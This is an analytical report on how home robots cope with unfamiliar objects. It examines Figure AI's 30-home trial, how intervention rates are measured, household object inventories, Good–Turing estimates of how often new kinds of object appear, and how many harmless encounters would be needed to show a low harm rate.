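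Vaussard and colleagues suggested a simpler record, in which a robot with a map would show its owner where it often needed help. If owners agreed to share these maps, researchers could at least count rescues per hour. To tell unknown objects from high door sills and rug tassels, they would also need a picture or short description of what had stopped the robot.

### Damage and injuries

Much of the harm reviewers describe is minor damage or mess. Lanctot mentions extension cords tangled in the brush, pet waste inside the machine and the risk of a robot pushing a full water bowl around. Owners usually deal with such accidents themselves, so there is no reliable count of them.

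Product recalls and hospital injury records are more likely to capture serious accidents, but they do not show how many hours the robots ran or how many unfamiliar objects they passed without harm. Ten reported injuries would be alarming if the robots had run for ten thousand hours, but reassuring if they had run for a billion. Many reports would also have nothing to do with recognition, such as a recall over an overheating battery.

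Injury records would also reflect the precautions people take. In the Swiss study, six of the nine households were afraid to let the robot clean while they were out, and people trusted it least when there were fragile objects on the floor. If someone lifts a vase out of the way just in time, no database records the near miss.

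## Company trials and paid deployments of general-purpose home robots

A few makers of general-purpose home robots, which are meant for many different chores, have begun to publish numbers. Vacuum makers publish almost none, despite having much more experience in homes. The largest trial of general-purpose robots so far appears to be by Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026, it reported that its robots had completed 56% of the chores they attempted in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure ran the trial and counted the successes itself.

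### Figure AI's 30 homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the tests, according to a thread by its chief executive, Adcock (2026). Presumably nobody was living in them at the time. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

The robots ran on a model called Helix 2.5. Figure trained it on Index, a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities, and then trained a separate version for each of three chores. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the model between them. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) reproduces the counts from Figure's chart. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, which are probably too narrow because many runs took place in the same home.

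| Chore | Required for success | Helix 2.5 | 95% interval | Same design without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% | 7 of 140 |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% | 12 of 140 |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet smooth | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–74% | 16 of 140 |
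| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% | 35 of 420 |

The scoring was stricter than in the π0.5 trials, which gave credit for partial progress. A run failed if the robot left one toy on the floor, took longer than one minute per toy or three minutes per towel, or needed a person to step in for safety. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and that the evaluations were blind, which presumably means the scorers did not know which model they were watching.

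GeekPark reports that the robots succeeded at least once in every home. With an average of 14 runs per home, that would be likely even if some homes were much harder than others. Success rates for each home would be more informative.

The robot may have handled individual toys more reliably than towels, even though tidying has the lowest score. A tidying run involves about 14 items, while a towel run involves only four. If every item in a run had the same independent chance of success, these scores would imply success rates of about 94% per toy ($0.40^{1/14}$) and 89% per towel ($0.62^{1/4}$).

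Figure's chart shows only the number of successes, so its 183 failures combine missed toys, bad folds, slow work and safety stops. A list of the toys that ended each failed tidying run would help to distinguish occasional fumbles from toys the robot can never put away. Two robots could each succeed in 40% of tidying runs, with 14 toys drawn at random for each run, but fail for different reasons. The first recognizes every toy but has a 6% chance of failing to get each one into the basket, so its failures would be spread over all the toys. The second can never put away one toy in sixteen, perhaps because it mistakes a knitted octopus for a cushion, but handles the rest without error. About 60% of its runs would include at least one toy it can't put away, and its failures would always involve the same few toys.

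### How unfamiliar were the objects?

Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the tests. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed the result. The tests used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

The specific objects were new to that training data, but it included others of the same kinds, so a new towel would not count as out-of-vocabulary. As Park and Infobae describe it, the check also covered only the chore data. Index probably contains many towels and soft toys. Staff scattered the toys around the room, and in one video a person handed the robot the basket, according to Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The trial therefore tested variety within three familiar chores and cannot show how often the robot would have failed with a household's own belongings.

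In the comparison without Index, both models learned the chores from the same data and faced the same sorts of home and object, but one was first trained on Index and the other started from random settings. By the formula given earlier for correct labels, training on Index prevented about 52% of the failures, assuming it never turned a success into a failure. At least half of the weaker model's failures were therefore avoidable without any data from the test homes. We can't tell how much of the gain came from better recognition and how much from better movement, because recordings of people can help with both.

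GeekPark reports that two competitors drew harsher conclusions. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, said the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalize at all.

Zhao's objection seems right for anyone deciding whether to leave a robot alone in a home, but Ensslen's objection goes beyond the data. To blame the failures on unfamiliar homes, we would need to know how often the same robot succeeds in familiar ones. If it also made 67% of beds in a home where it had trained, unfamiliarity would explain none of the bed-making failures. Black and colleagues made this comparison for π0.5.

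Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. GeekPark warns that this result is not comparable with the test using four towels and a basket, because each of Sunday's trials involved only one garment. At Sunday's rate, a robot would still fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, so the number of items alone does not explain the difference. Sunday's garments and rooms may have been much easier, and its results are self-reported.

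### Which chores have evidence from new homes

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, assessed six household tasks in February 2026 on a five-level scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". Rivière and Denain ran no trials of their own and relied mostly on companies' demonstrations and reported numbers.

None of the six tasks reached the fourth level, pilot deployment. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest, at "validated in lab". Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash were rated "significant limits in lab", and cooking was at the lowest level. Rivière and Denain found good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects only for laundry and tidying. They consider this kind of transfer the main bottleneck for household robots, since people don't want to retrain a robot after buying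 new pans.

Physical Intelligence reported 95% success in folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. The rate for jeans may be lower because they are harder to fold, regardless of whether they were unfamiliar. The company's π0.6 model also folded 50 new items in a new home. DYNA Robotics reported 99.4% success on more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run. The napkins were presumably much more alike than a family's laundry, so this result shows little about how the robot would handle an unfamiliar garment.

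Even for the two most advanced tasks, Rivière and Denain list unsolved problems, including new appliance controls, a nearly full dishwasher and dried-on food. The last two are unanticipated situations involving familiar objects. Figure's trial, seven months after the review, adds evidence of transfer for towels, toys and beds but none for kitchens, where a robot would meet more things that break or spill.

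### NEO and its remote experts

1X, another humanoid maker, is taking orders for a home robot called NEO. It costs $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or more complicated tasks.

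It is unclear how much of its work NEO does alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey and position paper from Grid Robotics, cites an October 2026 assessment in MIT Technology Review that the robot still needs a remote operator for most tasks. It also says that makers of consumer humanoids have not disclosed how many they have shipped. Neither the survey nor Market Business News gives an intervention rate for NEO. 1X is best placed to measure that rate because its own experts supervise the robot.

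Scheduled help would make any such rate hard to interpret. Suppose an owner wants ten chores done and books an expert for six of them. NEO tries the other four alone and needs a person to intervene in one. The intervention rate is 25% if it covers only the chores NEO tried alone, but a person was involved in seven of the ten. The owner probably books help for the chores that involve unusual objects, so the 25% rate would leave out many of NEO's encounters with such objects.

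### What an intervention rate measures

An intervention rate is the number of times a person takes over or stops the robot, divided by tasks or hours. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that interventions per task should become a standard measure for deployed robots, because people still do much of the deciding, checking and recovering. It also asks developers to publish their definition of an intervention along with the rate. The available reports show why this is necessary:

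| Company | Where | Reported result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 30 rented homes | 56% of 420 whole tasks | A safety intervention counted as a failure |
| 1X | Customers' homes (planned) | None given | Remote experts by appointment |
| DYNA | One 24-hour run | 99.4% of 850+ napkins | No interventions |
| DYNA | Ten commercial laundry clients | Over 200,000 towels, 99% accepted | None given |
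| Loki Robotics | Campuses and offices | Eight-hour shifts for over six months | "Many edge cases" needed remote operation |

The last three rows come from Rivière and Denain's review and do not involve homes. Loki's robots clean buildings, and "edge cases" could mean unknown objects, blocked doors or many other problems. DYNA's napkin run needed no human intervention, but its 99.4% success rate on 850 napkins implies about five failures, so counting interventions can miss failures.

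People also intervene for reasons unrelated to recognition. The gripper may slip, or a child may walk past and the operator may stop the arm as a precaution. The operator may also lose patience with a slow robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites one test of physical robots in which tasks took about 100 times as long as a person would need.

In a hypothetical example, operators intervene 20 times in 100 chores. Eight of these interventions follow a weak grasp, five are for slow progress, four are precautions and three involve an unrecognized object. The company then fits a better gripper, which halves the grasping problems, and tells operators to wait longer, which eliminates the interventions for slow progress. The intervention rate falls from 20 to 11 per 100 chores, although the robot can't recognize any more objects than before.

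Automatic stops raise a similar problem. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study of software that watches for failures and stops the robot. Even with an idealized version, unnecessary resets would outweigh the benefit of stopping early if the false-alarm rate exceeded about 2% to 3%. Developers therefore have good reason to make such software less cautious, which would lower the intervention rate whether or not the robot had become safer.

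The most serious omission is unknown objects that nobody notices. If the robot confidently mistakes one thing for another, nothing prompts it to call for help, and a remote expert who isn't watching won't know to step in. Models are still poor at detecting gaps in their knowledge. On one benchmark the survey cites, the best model identified 43% of the questions it could not answer from its observations, compared with 91% for people.

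### A log entry that separates the causes

A more useful record would have an entry for every unlisted object or unanticipated situation, and for every failure or intervention, whether or not they coincide. Each entry needs four things: the object or situation, the list it was missing from, what the robot did, and the outcome. These are four invented entries from one home:

| Object or situation | Missing from | Robot's response | Outcome |
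|---|---|---|---|
| Knitted octopus on the floor | Detector's labels | Took it for a cushion and left it | Tidying failed, no intervention |
| Grill lighter among the toys | Safety rules | Put it in the toy basket | Tidying counted as a success |
| Bath towel | No list | Dropped it three times | Operator took over |
| Cat asleep under the duvet | No list (unanticipated situation) | Kept pulling the duvet | Operator stopped the robot |

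A log of interventions alone would include the towel and the cat but miss both out-of-vocabulary objects, including the lighter, which is now in a basket that a child will empty. A researcher could calculate an encounter rate from all four entries and the hours of operation, and a failure share if the log also gave the reason for each failure. Each entry should also identify the version of the object list, since a software update may add new objects, such as octopuses.

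The robot cannot fill in the second column reliably, because it may not detect when it has misnamed something. A person would have to name the objects from the recordings, but could review just a random sample of hours. If reviewers checked 20 hours chosen at random from 2,000 and found 60 encounters, they would estimate three per hour. A sample of only interventions or complaints would not support this calculation.

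Training data are much harder to search than a list of 200 labels, but Figure has already checked its test objects against the chore data. It could run the same check on objects its robots meet in use, and extend the check to Index.

### Will more data from homes close the gap?

Figure argues that its robots mostly need more experience. Its *Project Go-Big* describes recording people in real homes and using only those recordings, with no robot demonstrations, to teach a robot to navigate cluttered rooms. Figure's video collection, Index, has since grown much larger. Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that more than 86,000 people a week contribute through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, more than 100 times all the household-robot data behind π0.5. Video from so many homes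 surely includes many objects that no designer would have thought to list.

Figure also tested whether more data helps. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell with each increase. Figure used the results from the first three models to predict the fourth model's error almost exactly. According to GeekPark, if this trend continues, Figure can attribute its current failures to too little data and computing power.

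However, the trend is in prediction error, and the published comparison of success in the 30 homes has only two points, with and without Index. Average error can also fall without any progress on rare objects. If 2% of the recorded movements involve rare objects and the model improves by 10% on only the other movements, average error falls by 9.8%, assuming both groups started with the same error. To support the claim that data closes the gap, Figure would have to report the trend separately for objects that rarely or never appear in Index.

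Each time a remote expert takes over from NEO in a paying customer's home, 1X could save an example of a situation the robot could not handle, followed by a person handling it through the same robot. Recordings of people cannot provide this. It is probably the best argument that deployment will help with unusual objects. Collecting these examples depends on someone noticing the problem, so they would help more with the dropped towel than with the lighter.

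Outsiders can't check Figure's results without the logs. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer-reviewed. Adcock posted four hours of video, which is more than most companies release, but it cannot show the whole trial unless it is heavily sped up. Zhidx timed one set of four towels at over five minutes, and at that pace the 87 successful towel runs alone would last more than seven hours. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News.

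A falling intervention rate would be just as hard to verify, since a company could lower the rate by offering easier chores, encouraging owners to book experts or telling operators to wait. Independent reviewers could guard against this by choosing which hours to sample and applying one definition throughout. Privacy is an obstacle because the recordings show people's homes. Market Business News advises buyers to find out what the robot records and when an operator connects. But a company could let reviewers see the footage confidentially and publish only counts by kind of object, combined across many homes.

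## How many kinds of object homes contain

Researchers have counted the objects in homes more thoroughly than they have recorded what robots encounter there. An inventory can show how varied household objects are, and statisticians have a simple way to use it to estimate the chance that the next object will be of a new kind. It can't provide an encounter rate, because it doesn't show which objects come near a robot or how often.

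### Possessions in 32 Los Angeles homes

Between 2001 and 2005, a team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) spent a week with each of 32 local families. Both parents in each family had jobs, and at least one child was between 7 and 12 years old. Arnold, Graesch and colleagues describe the results in *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (2017, first published in 2012).

The researchers took nearly 20,000 photographs of the homes. Coders went through the pictures room by room and counted objects of roughly 200 types, estimating the numbers for abundant things such as books and toys. They counted only visible objects, which excluded anything in a drawer, box or cabinet or behind something else.

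Arnold and colleagues found 2,260 objects in two bedrooms and the living room of the first home they studied, which had 980 square feet (91 square metres) of floor space. One garage held 511 visible objects in nearly 65 categories, and they think the true totals for garages may be two or three times their counts. Home offices held between 21 and 2,337 visible objects, not including paper.

A few types of object made up much of the total. The average family had 438 visible books and magazines, 212 music CDs, 139 toys, 90 DVDs and videotapes, and 39 pairs of shoes. A robot able to identify books, disc cases and shoes would recognize most of these more than 900 objects.

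The inventory doesn't show how many kinds of object the homes contained, because the coders sorted everything into a scheme of about 200 types and could not have counted more than that. OK-Robot's label list is about the same length by coincidence.

A much larger figure of 300,000 items in the average American home also circulates. The Simplicity Habit's *How Much Stuff Is In the Average American Home?* reports finding no hard data behind this figure, which it traces to a 2014 *Los Angeles Times* article that cites Regina Lark, a professional organizer. In Clear Path's *Are there 300,000 Things in a Home?*, Lark says she has often wondered whether she could study the average number, which suggests she had not done so.

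A home with 300,000 things would have more than 130 times as many as the UCLA coders saw in those three rooms. That might be possible if someone counted every staple and sheet of paper. But the number of kinds of object matters more to a robot's designer than the total, because a thousand identical staples are all one kind.

### Rare kinds in labelled photographs

For *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) wanted a collection of labelled photographs that included rare objects, so they started with pictures that other researchers had gathered without knowing which categories would matter. Annotators visited each picture repeatedly, and each time they either marked an object from a category that nobody had marked there yet or skipped the picture. A picture was finished after three skips.

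The annotators chose names from a list of 1,723 concrete nouns, cut from 8,800 after trial runs. In the first 5,000 pictures they found 977 categories, half of which had nine or fewer examples. The total had reached 1,415 by the end of the next large batch of 38,500 pictures, and another batch of the same size added only 83. Some of this slowing would have happened anyway because the list of names was fixed.

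The final version has 1,203 categories, because the researchers removed those whose examples looked too inconsistent. *MosaicFusion* (2023) gives the breakdown for its 100,000 training pictures:

| Training pictures containing the category | Categories | Share of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 337 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 461 | 38% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 34% |

Two thirds of the categories appear in 100 or fewer of the 100,000 training pictures. This long tail makes up a much smaller share of appearances than of categories. The 337 rarest categories, 28% of the total, account for at most 3,370 appearances. If the training pictures average 3.4 categories each, as the first 5,000 did, there are about 340,000 appearances in total, and the rarest categories would supply only about 1% of them.

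That 1% is probably too low for the real world. Two people had to agree independently on an object's name before it entered the collection, which must have excluded many obscure things. The pictures also include streets and boats, so the figures illustrate the general pattern of many rare kinds of object but don't measure how many a kitchen contains.

Detectors do worse on rare categories. Gupta and colleagues trained a standard closed-set detector on an early version of the collection and scored it from 0 to 100 on how completely and accurately it found each category. It averaged 27.9 on frequent categories and 3.4 on rare ones. When they showed it pictures containing rare categories more often during training, its score on rare categories rose to 13.4 and its score on frequent ones barely changed. Detectors have improved greatly since 2019, but the experiment shows that poor performance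 on rare categories depends partly on how developers train the detector.

The boundaries between kinds of object are also unclear. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a toy deer, which is both a toy and a deer. A detector that reports only one can be marked wrong if the annotator chose the other. The same problem affects any count of the kinds of object in a home.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar-looking things

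An object can belong to a listed category and still look nothing like the examples a detector learned from. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, 2019) tested this with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph includes an estimate of the family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

Researchers tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, on 117 classes of item. A system counted as correct on an item if human reviewers judged that any of its top five answers matched. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and roughly 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

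One photograph shows soap in a home in Nepal, and the systems' answers included cheese, bread and turmeric. For soap in a British home, one system suggested a soap dispenser. DeVries and colleagues say context also matters, as with toothbrushes in homes that have no bathroom. They trace much of the problem to training pictures, which came disproportionately from richer countries and from searches in English. Adding "soap" to a robot's label list would not have helped in the Nepalese home, because the systems did not lack the word.

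Some of the apparent errors may come from Dollar Street's labels, which sometimes describe what an item is for. For example, a pot that keeps food cool may be labelled "refrigerator". To address this, *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives each picture two descriptions, one of the object's function and one of the object itself. It describes a straw mat labelled "bed" as a "straw mat" that people use for sleeping. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators labelled about 14,000 of the pictures for features such as pose, size and partial concealment, to help separate the possible causes of errors.

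The accuracy figures describe systems from February 2019, so today's gap could be quite different. The collection still shows why an inventory of homes in Los Angeles or New York is a poor guide to homes elsewhere. A robot that has learned what beds look like in one country may treat a straw sleeping mat in another as floor.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose a robot has met $N$ objects at random, and each object has probability $p_k$ of being of kind $k$. Kind $k$ has not yet turned up with probability $(1-p_k)^N$. The missing mass $M_N$ is the total probability of all the kinds that have not turned up, so on average it is

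$$E[M_N] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^N$$

Nobody knows the values of $p_k$, especially for kinds that nobody has seen. But we can count $n_1$, the number of kinds that turned up exactly once. Its average is

$$E[n_1] = \sum_k N p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the average missing mass after $N-1$ objects, which is almost the same as after $N$. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

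$$M_N \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

There is also an intuitive reason why it works. An object taken out of the pile would be new to someone who had seen only the rest if the rest contained no other object of its kind. This is true of exactly the $n_1$ objects whose kind appears once.

Arnold and colleagues list everything on the refrigerator doors of two families. Family 1 had 97 objects: 52 magnets, 35 photographs, 6 magnetic photo frames, and one each of a child's picture, a schedule, a postcard and an award. Four kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance of the next object on that door being a new kind is 4/97, or about 4%.

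The 4% estimate was for additional objects from Family 1's refrigerator door. It can be far too low for another family's door, because families decorate differently. Of the 78 objects on Family 19's door, 21 (27%) were of kinds absent from Family 1's, including 12 calendars.

### How much of the tenth home was new

OK-Robot's published results allow the same check on objects that a robot had to fetch. Liu and colleagues list 152 first-pass objects from Homes 1 to 9 and 19 from Home 10. The check is how many of those 19 were of a kind that had not come up in the other nine homes. These are new hand counts, as in the earlier label comparison.

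The number of kinds of object in a home depends on how finely one divides them, so there are two rules for dividing them. Both ignore colour, brand and packaging, unless the request names only the packaging, as in "brown box".

- **Broad rule:** two objects are the same kind if the same main noun, or a plain synonym, fits both. All toys are one kind, and so are all sprays.
- **Narrow rule:** someone who asked the robot for one would also have to accept the other. A toy bear won't do for a toy dragon, but herbal tea will do for green tea.

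| Objects in Home 10 | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| New under both rules | 8 | Trail mix, powder, cough syrup, earphones, deodorant stick, speaker, workout gripper, game controller |
| New under the narrow rule only | 3 | Toy dragon, hair treatment medicine, bulb adapter |
| Familiar under both rules | 8 | Two body sprays, hand sanitizer, toy plant, shirt, apple bag, green tea, brown box |

Under the broad rule, 8 of the 19 objects were new (42%, 95% interval 23% to 64%), compared with 11 under the narrow rule (58%, 95% interval 36% to 77%). Counting packaging words as matches would reduce the number of new objects to five, but it would also mean treating a bag of trail mix and a shopping bag as the same kind of object.

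The Good–Turing estimate from the first nine homes would have predicted fewer:

| Rule | Kinds seen once among 152 objects | Estimated missing mass | Expected new in Home 10 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 38 | 25% | About 5 | 8 |
| Narrow | 64 | 42% | 8 | 11 |

Borderline decisions could change the counts of kinds seen only once by several. With only 19 objects, chance could easily explain the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. The gap could also reflect the refrigerator problem, since the estimate assumes that every object is drawn independently from a single pool, while the game controller and workout gripper in Home 10 were there because of who lived there.

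Objects of new kinds became less common after the first few homes but kept appearing. Under the narrow rule, all 17 objects in Home 2 were of kinds absent from Home 1. The number of objects of new kinds fell to 13 of 16 in Home 3, 13 of 17 in Home 4 and 10 of 17 in Home 5. In Homes 6 to 10 it ranged from 5 to 11 per home with no clear trend, and 38 of the 87 objects in those homes (44%) were of a kind not found in any earlier home. Ten homes are too few to show how slowly the figure would fall after that, but it showed no sign of nearing zero.

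These percentages probably overstate how often a robot would meet something new. The experimenters chose the objects, and people who want to test a robot on varied objects may skip a second book or a third bottle. A robot driving past a bookcase in Los Angeles would meet the same kind of object hundreds of times. The requirement that every object fit in the gripper has the opposite effect, because it excluded furniture, large appliances and pets.

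The robot may still recognize an object that did not appear in the first nine homes. Under the looser of the two coding rules used earlier, 7 of the 11 new objects match a label on the detector's list, in several cases because the request mentions a bottle or a bag. The map located 10 of the 11 new objects and 7 of the 8 familiar ones. The detector and the models behind it were trained on far more pictures than nine homes could supply.

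The count is more relevant to someone who writes rules or collects demonstrations by visiting homes. A designer who wrote a handling rule for every kind of object requested in nine homes would have written 93, counting kinds of object under the narrow rule. Those handling rules would still have missed about half of what the experimenters picked up in the tenth home.

### What happens when a robot stays

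Most home robots will stay in one home for years, which should make their surroundings much more predictable. The missing-mass formula shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a robot handles 50 objects a day. A kind that makes up 1 in 100 of those objects is almost certain to appear within two weeks. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 has a 93% chance of still being unseen after two weeks, and a 16% chance after a year. The robot is therefore likely to keep meeting rare kinds for the first time long after it has seen the common ones.

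Many of the objects a robot first encounters late will have been in the home all along. The UCLA coders could not see into drawers, cupboards and stacked boxes, and a robot can't either until someone opens them. Arnold and colleagues also found seasonal items in the garages. A robot that starts work in spring may not see the Christmas decorations for nine months, though it would recognize them the following year if it remembered them.

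Other objects come from outside. If $\lambda$ is the number of objects from the existing household that a robot meets each week, $a$ is the number of newly arrived objects it meets, and $v$ is the share of those that are of a kind new to the home, then

$$\text{new kinds met per week} \approx \lambda M_N + a v$$

The first term, for objects already in the home, shrinks as the robot gains experience, but the second, for new arrivals, does not. Suppose the robot in the example meets 350 household objects a week and the missing mass has fallen to 0.2% after a year. It then meets 0.7 new kinds a week among those objects. If it also meets 20 new arrivals a week and 5% of them are of a new kind, they add one more new kind a week. By then, shopping and gifts account for more new kinds than the objects that were in the home when the robot arrived.

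No study here measures $a$ or $v$, but Arnold and colleagues give some idea of when they would be high. Their data suggest that each new child increases a family's possessions by about 30% during the preschool years. A new baby means objects that a childless home may never have contained, such as bottle warmers and teething rings, and some of them end up on the floor. In the mid-2000s, American families spent more than $240 per child on toys each year. An illness, a new hobby or a relative moving in could also bring new kinds of object into a home, and a visitor can bring a walking stick or a dog for an afternoon.

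New products also add to the kinds of object in homes. The UCLA inventory, with its hundreds of CDs and videotapes per family, already looks dated. It presumably included no air fryers, since they reached the market only after the fieldwork ended. About two decades later, the Dobb-E researchers had their robot try to open an air fryer in four of their ten New York homes.

All of this concerns kinds of object that are new to the robot in that home. How often it meets objects missing from its detector's labels may not fall over time, because a lamp that isn't on the list will stay unlisted until someone adds it. A robot benefits from staying in one home only if it remembers what it has seen and can learn what those things are, for example by asking the people who live there.

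## What the long tail implies for safety design

New kinds of object keep arriving in homes, so a designer cannot complete the list of objects before the robot goes on sale. What matters for safety is how many encounters with unlisted things end in harm. That number is a product of three factors:

$$\text{harms per year} = E \times m \times h$$

$E$ is the number of encounters per year with unknown objects or situations, $m$ is the chance that the robot mishandles one, and $h$ is the chance that the mishandling injures someone or damages something.

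Nobody appears to have published all three of the relevant rates for any home robot: how often it meets a new kind of object, how often it mishandles one, and how often those mistakes do harm. The numbers here are therefore assumed. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a robot that meets one new kind of object a week. Together the robots have 520,000 such encounters a year. If they mishandle 1 in 100, and 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes does harm, then 1 encounter in 100,000 ends in harm, or about 5 a year.

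Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a release from the International Federation of Robotics. Sales of consumer service robots rose 37% that year. If the number of robots in homes grew that fast and the risk per robot stayed the same, harms per year would double in a little over two years.

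The example counts each kind of object once, when it first turns up. Counting every pass would also work if $m$ and $h$ used the same definition. But multiplying the number of passes by a mishandling rate measured when robots first pick things up would make the estimate far too high.

### Why fixing known surprises can stall

The obvious way to lower $m$ is to log each surprise, fix it and update every robot. How well this works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows this with two invented examples about self-driving cars. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

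In one example, a car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other example, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The engineers see only 1% of these kinds, and after they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The same arithmetic works for a home robot. Suppose surprises occur in 1% of its tasks and its makers record 100,000 tasks. With $K$ equally rare kinds of surprise, each occurring in a fraction $p$ of tasks, the expected number of kinds seen in $n$ tasks is

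$$K\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

| | 10 kinds of surprise | 10,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000,000 tasks |
| Surprises in 100,000 tasks | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds among them | 10 | About 950 |
| Surprise rate after fixing those kinds | 0% | About 0.9% |

With 10,000 kinds, the engineers make about 95 times as many fixes for a tenth of the benefit.

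A company can use its own log to tell whether its robots face a few kinds of surprise or thousands. Suppose the log holds 1,000 surprises. If there are 10 equally common kinds, each appears about 100 times. If there are 10,000, about 900 of the logged surprises are the only one of their kind, so by the missing-mass estimate the next surprise has about a 90% chance of being a kind not yet in the log.

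How quickly a large fleet can find and fix surprises depends on how many kinds there are. Robots in 10,000 homes, each doing ten tasks a day, complete 100,000 tasks daily. Suppose 1% of tasks involve a surprise. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, the company would see half of them within a week. If there are 10 million, each would occur only once in a billion tasks, and a year of logging and fixing would lower the rate only to about 0.96%.

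Surprises come from combinations of objects as well as from single objects, so ten million kinds is less absurd for a household than it may sound. A thousand familiar kinds of object make nearly 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Almost all are harmless, but a robot that recognizes both towels and heaters may hang a towel over a heater. Koopman gives a similar example from the road in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set may well include the person, the pole and the sign, but the car still has to work out how they relate.

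A fix may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to remove, because engineers must find training data that will change it. Home robots that learn to turn camera images into movements could have the same problem, since engineers can't add a missing object to a list.

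However, one fix may cover many related surprises. If each fix covered 20 kinds, the 10,000 kinds would behave like 500, and after 100,000 tasks the surprise rate would fall to about 0.14% instead of 0.9%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Koopman, 2018) recommends generalizing from observed data to whole classes of unusual situation. There is some evidence that home robots can generalize this way, since web data helped π0.5 with objects it had never handled. But no home trial appears to have measured how many other surprises a typical fix prevents.

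### How many harmless encounters are enough

A company might prefer to show that its robot is already safe by pointing to a clean record. If each encounter has an independent chance $p$ of causing harm, the chance of getting through $n$ encounters without any is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

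By the rule of three, if none of $n$ encounters with unfamiliar objects or situations causes harm, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 such encounters, all harmless.

Published studies are far smaller. The table gives the bound each study could have supported if every trial in it had been a harmless encounter with something unknown.

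| Trials | Number | Harm rate below about |
|---|---|---|
| OK-Robot, first-pass requests with no matching label | 52 | 1 in 17 |
| OK-Robot, all first-pass requests | 171 | 1 in 57 |
| Figure's 30 homes | 420 | 1 in 140 |
| GOAT | 675 | 1 in 225 |
| Dobb-E | 1,090 | 1 in 363 |
| Required for the assumed rate | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

These bounds are too generous because most of the objects were familiar kinds and none of the studies published a systematic count of injuries and damage. Even with these generous bounds, the largest trial is about 275 times too small.

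The robots in the 10,000 homes would reach 300,000 encounters in 30 weeks. If their true harm rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, they would cause three harms on average, with only a 5% chance of causing none. For an 80% chance of no harms, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 1.3 million. In a longer test of a million encounters, up to four harms would still support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

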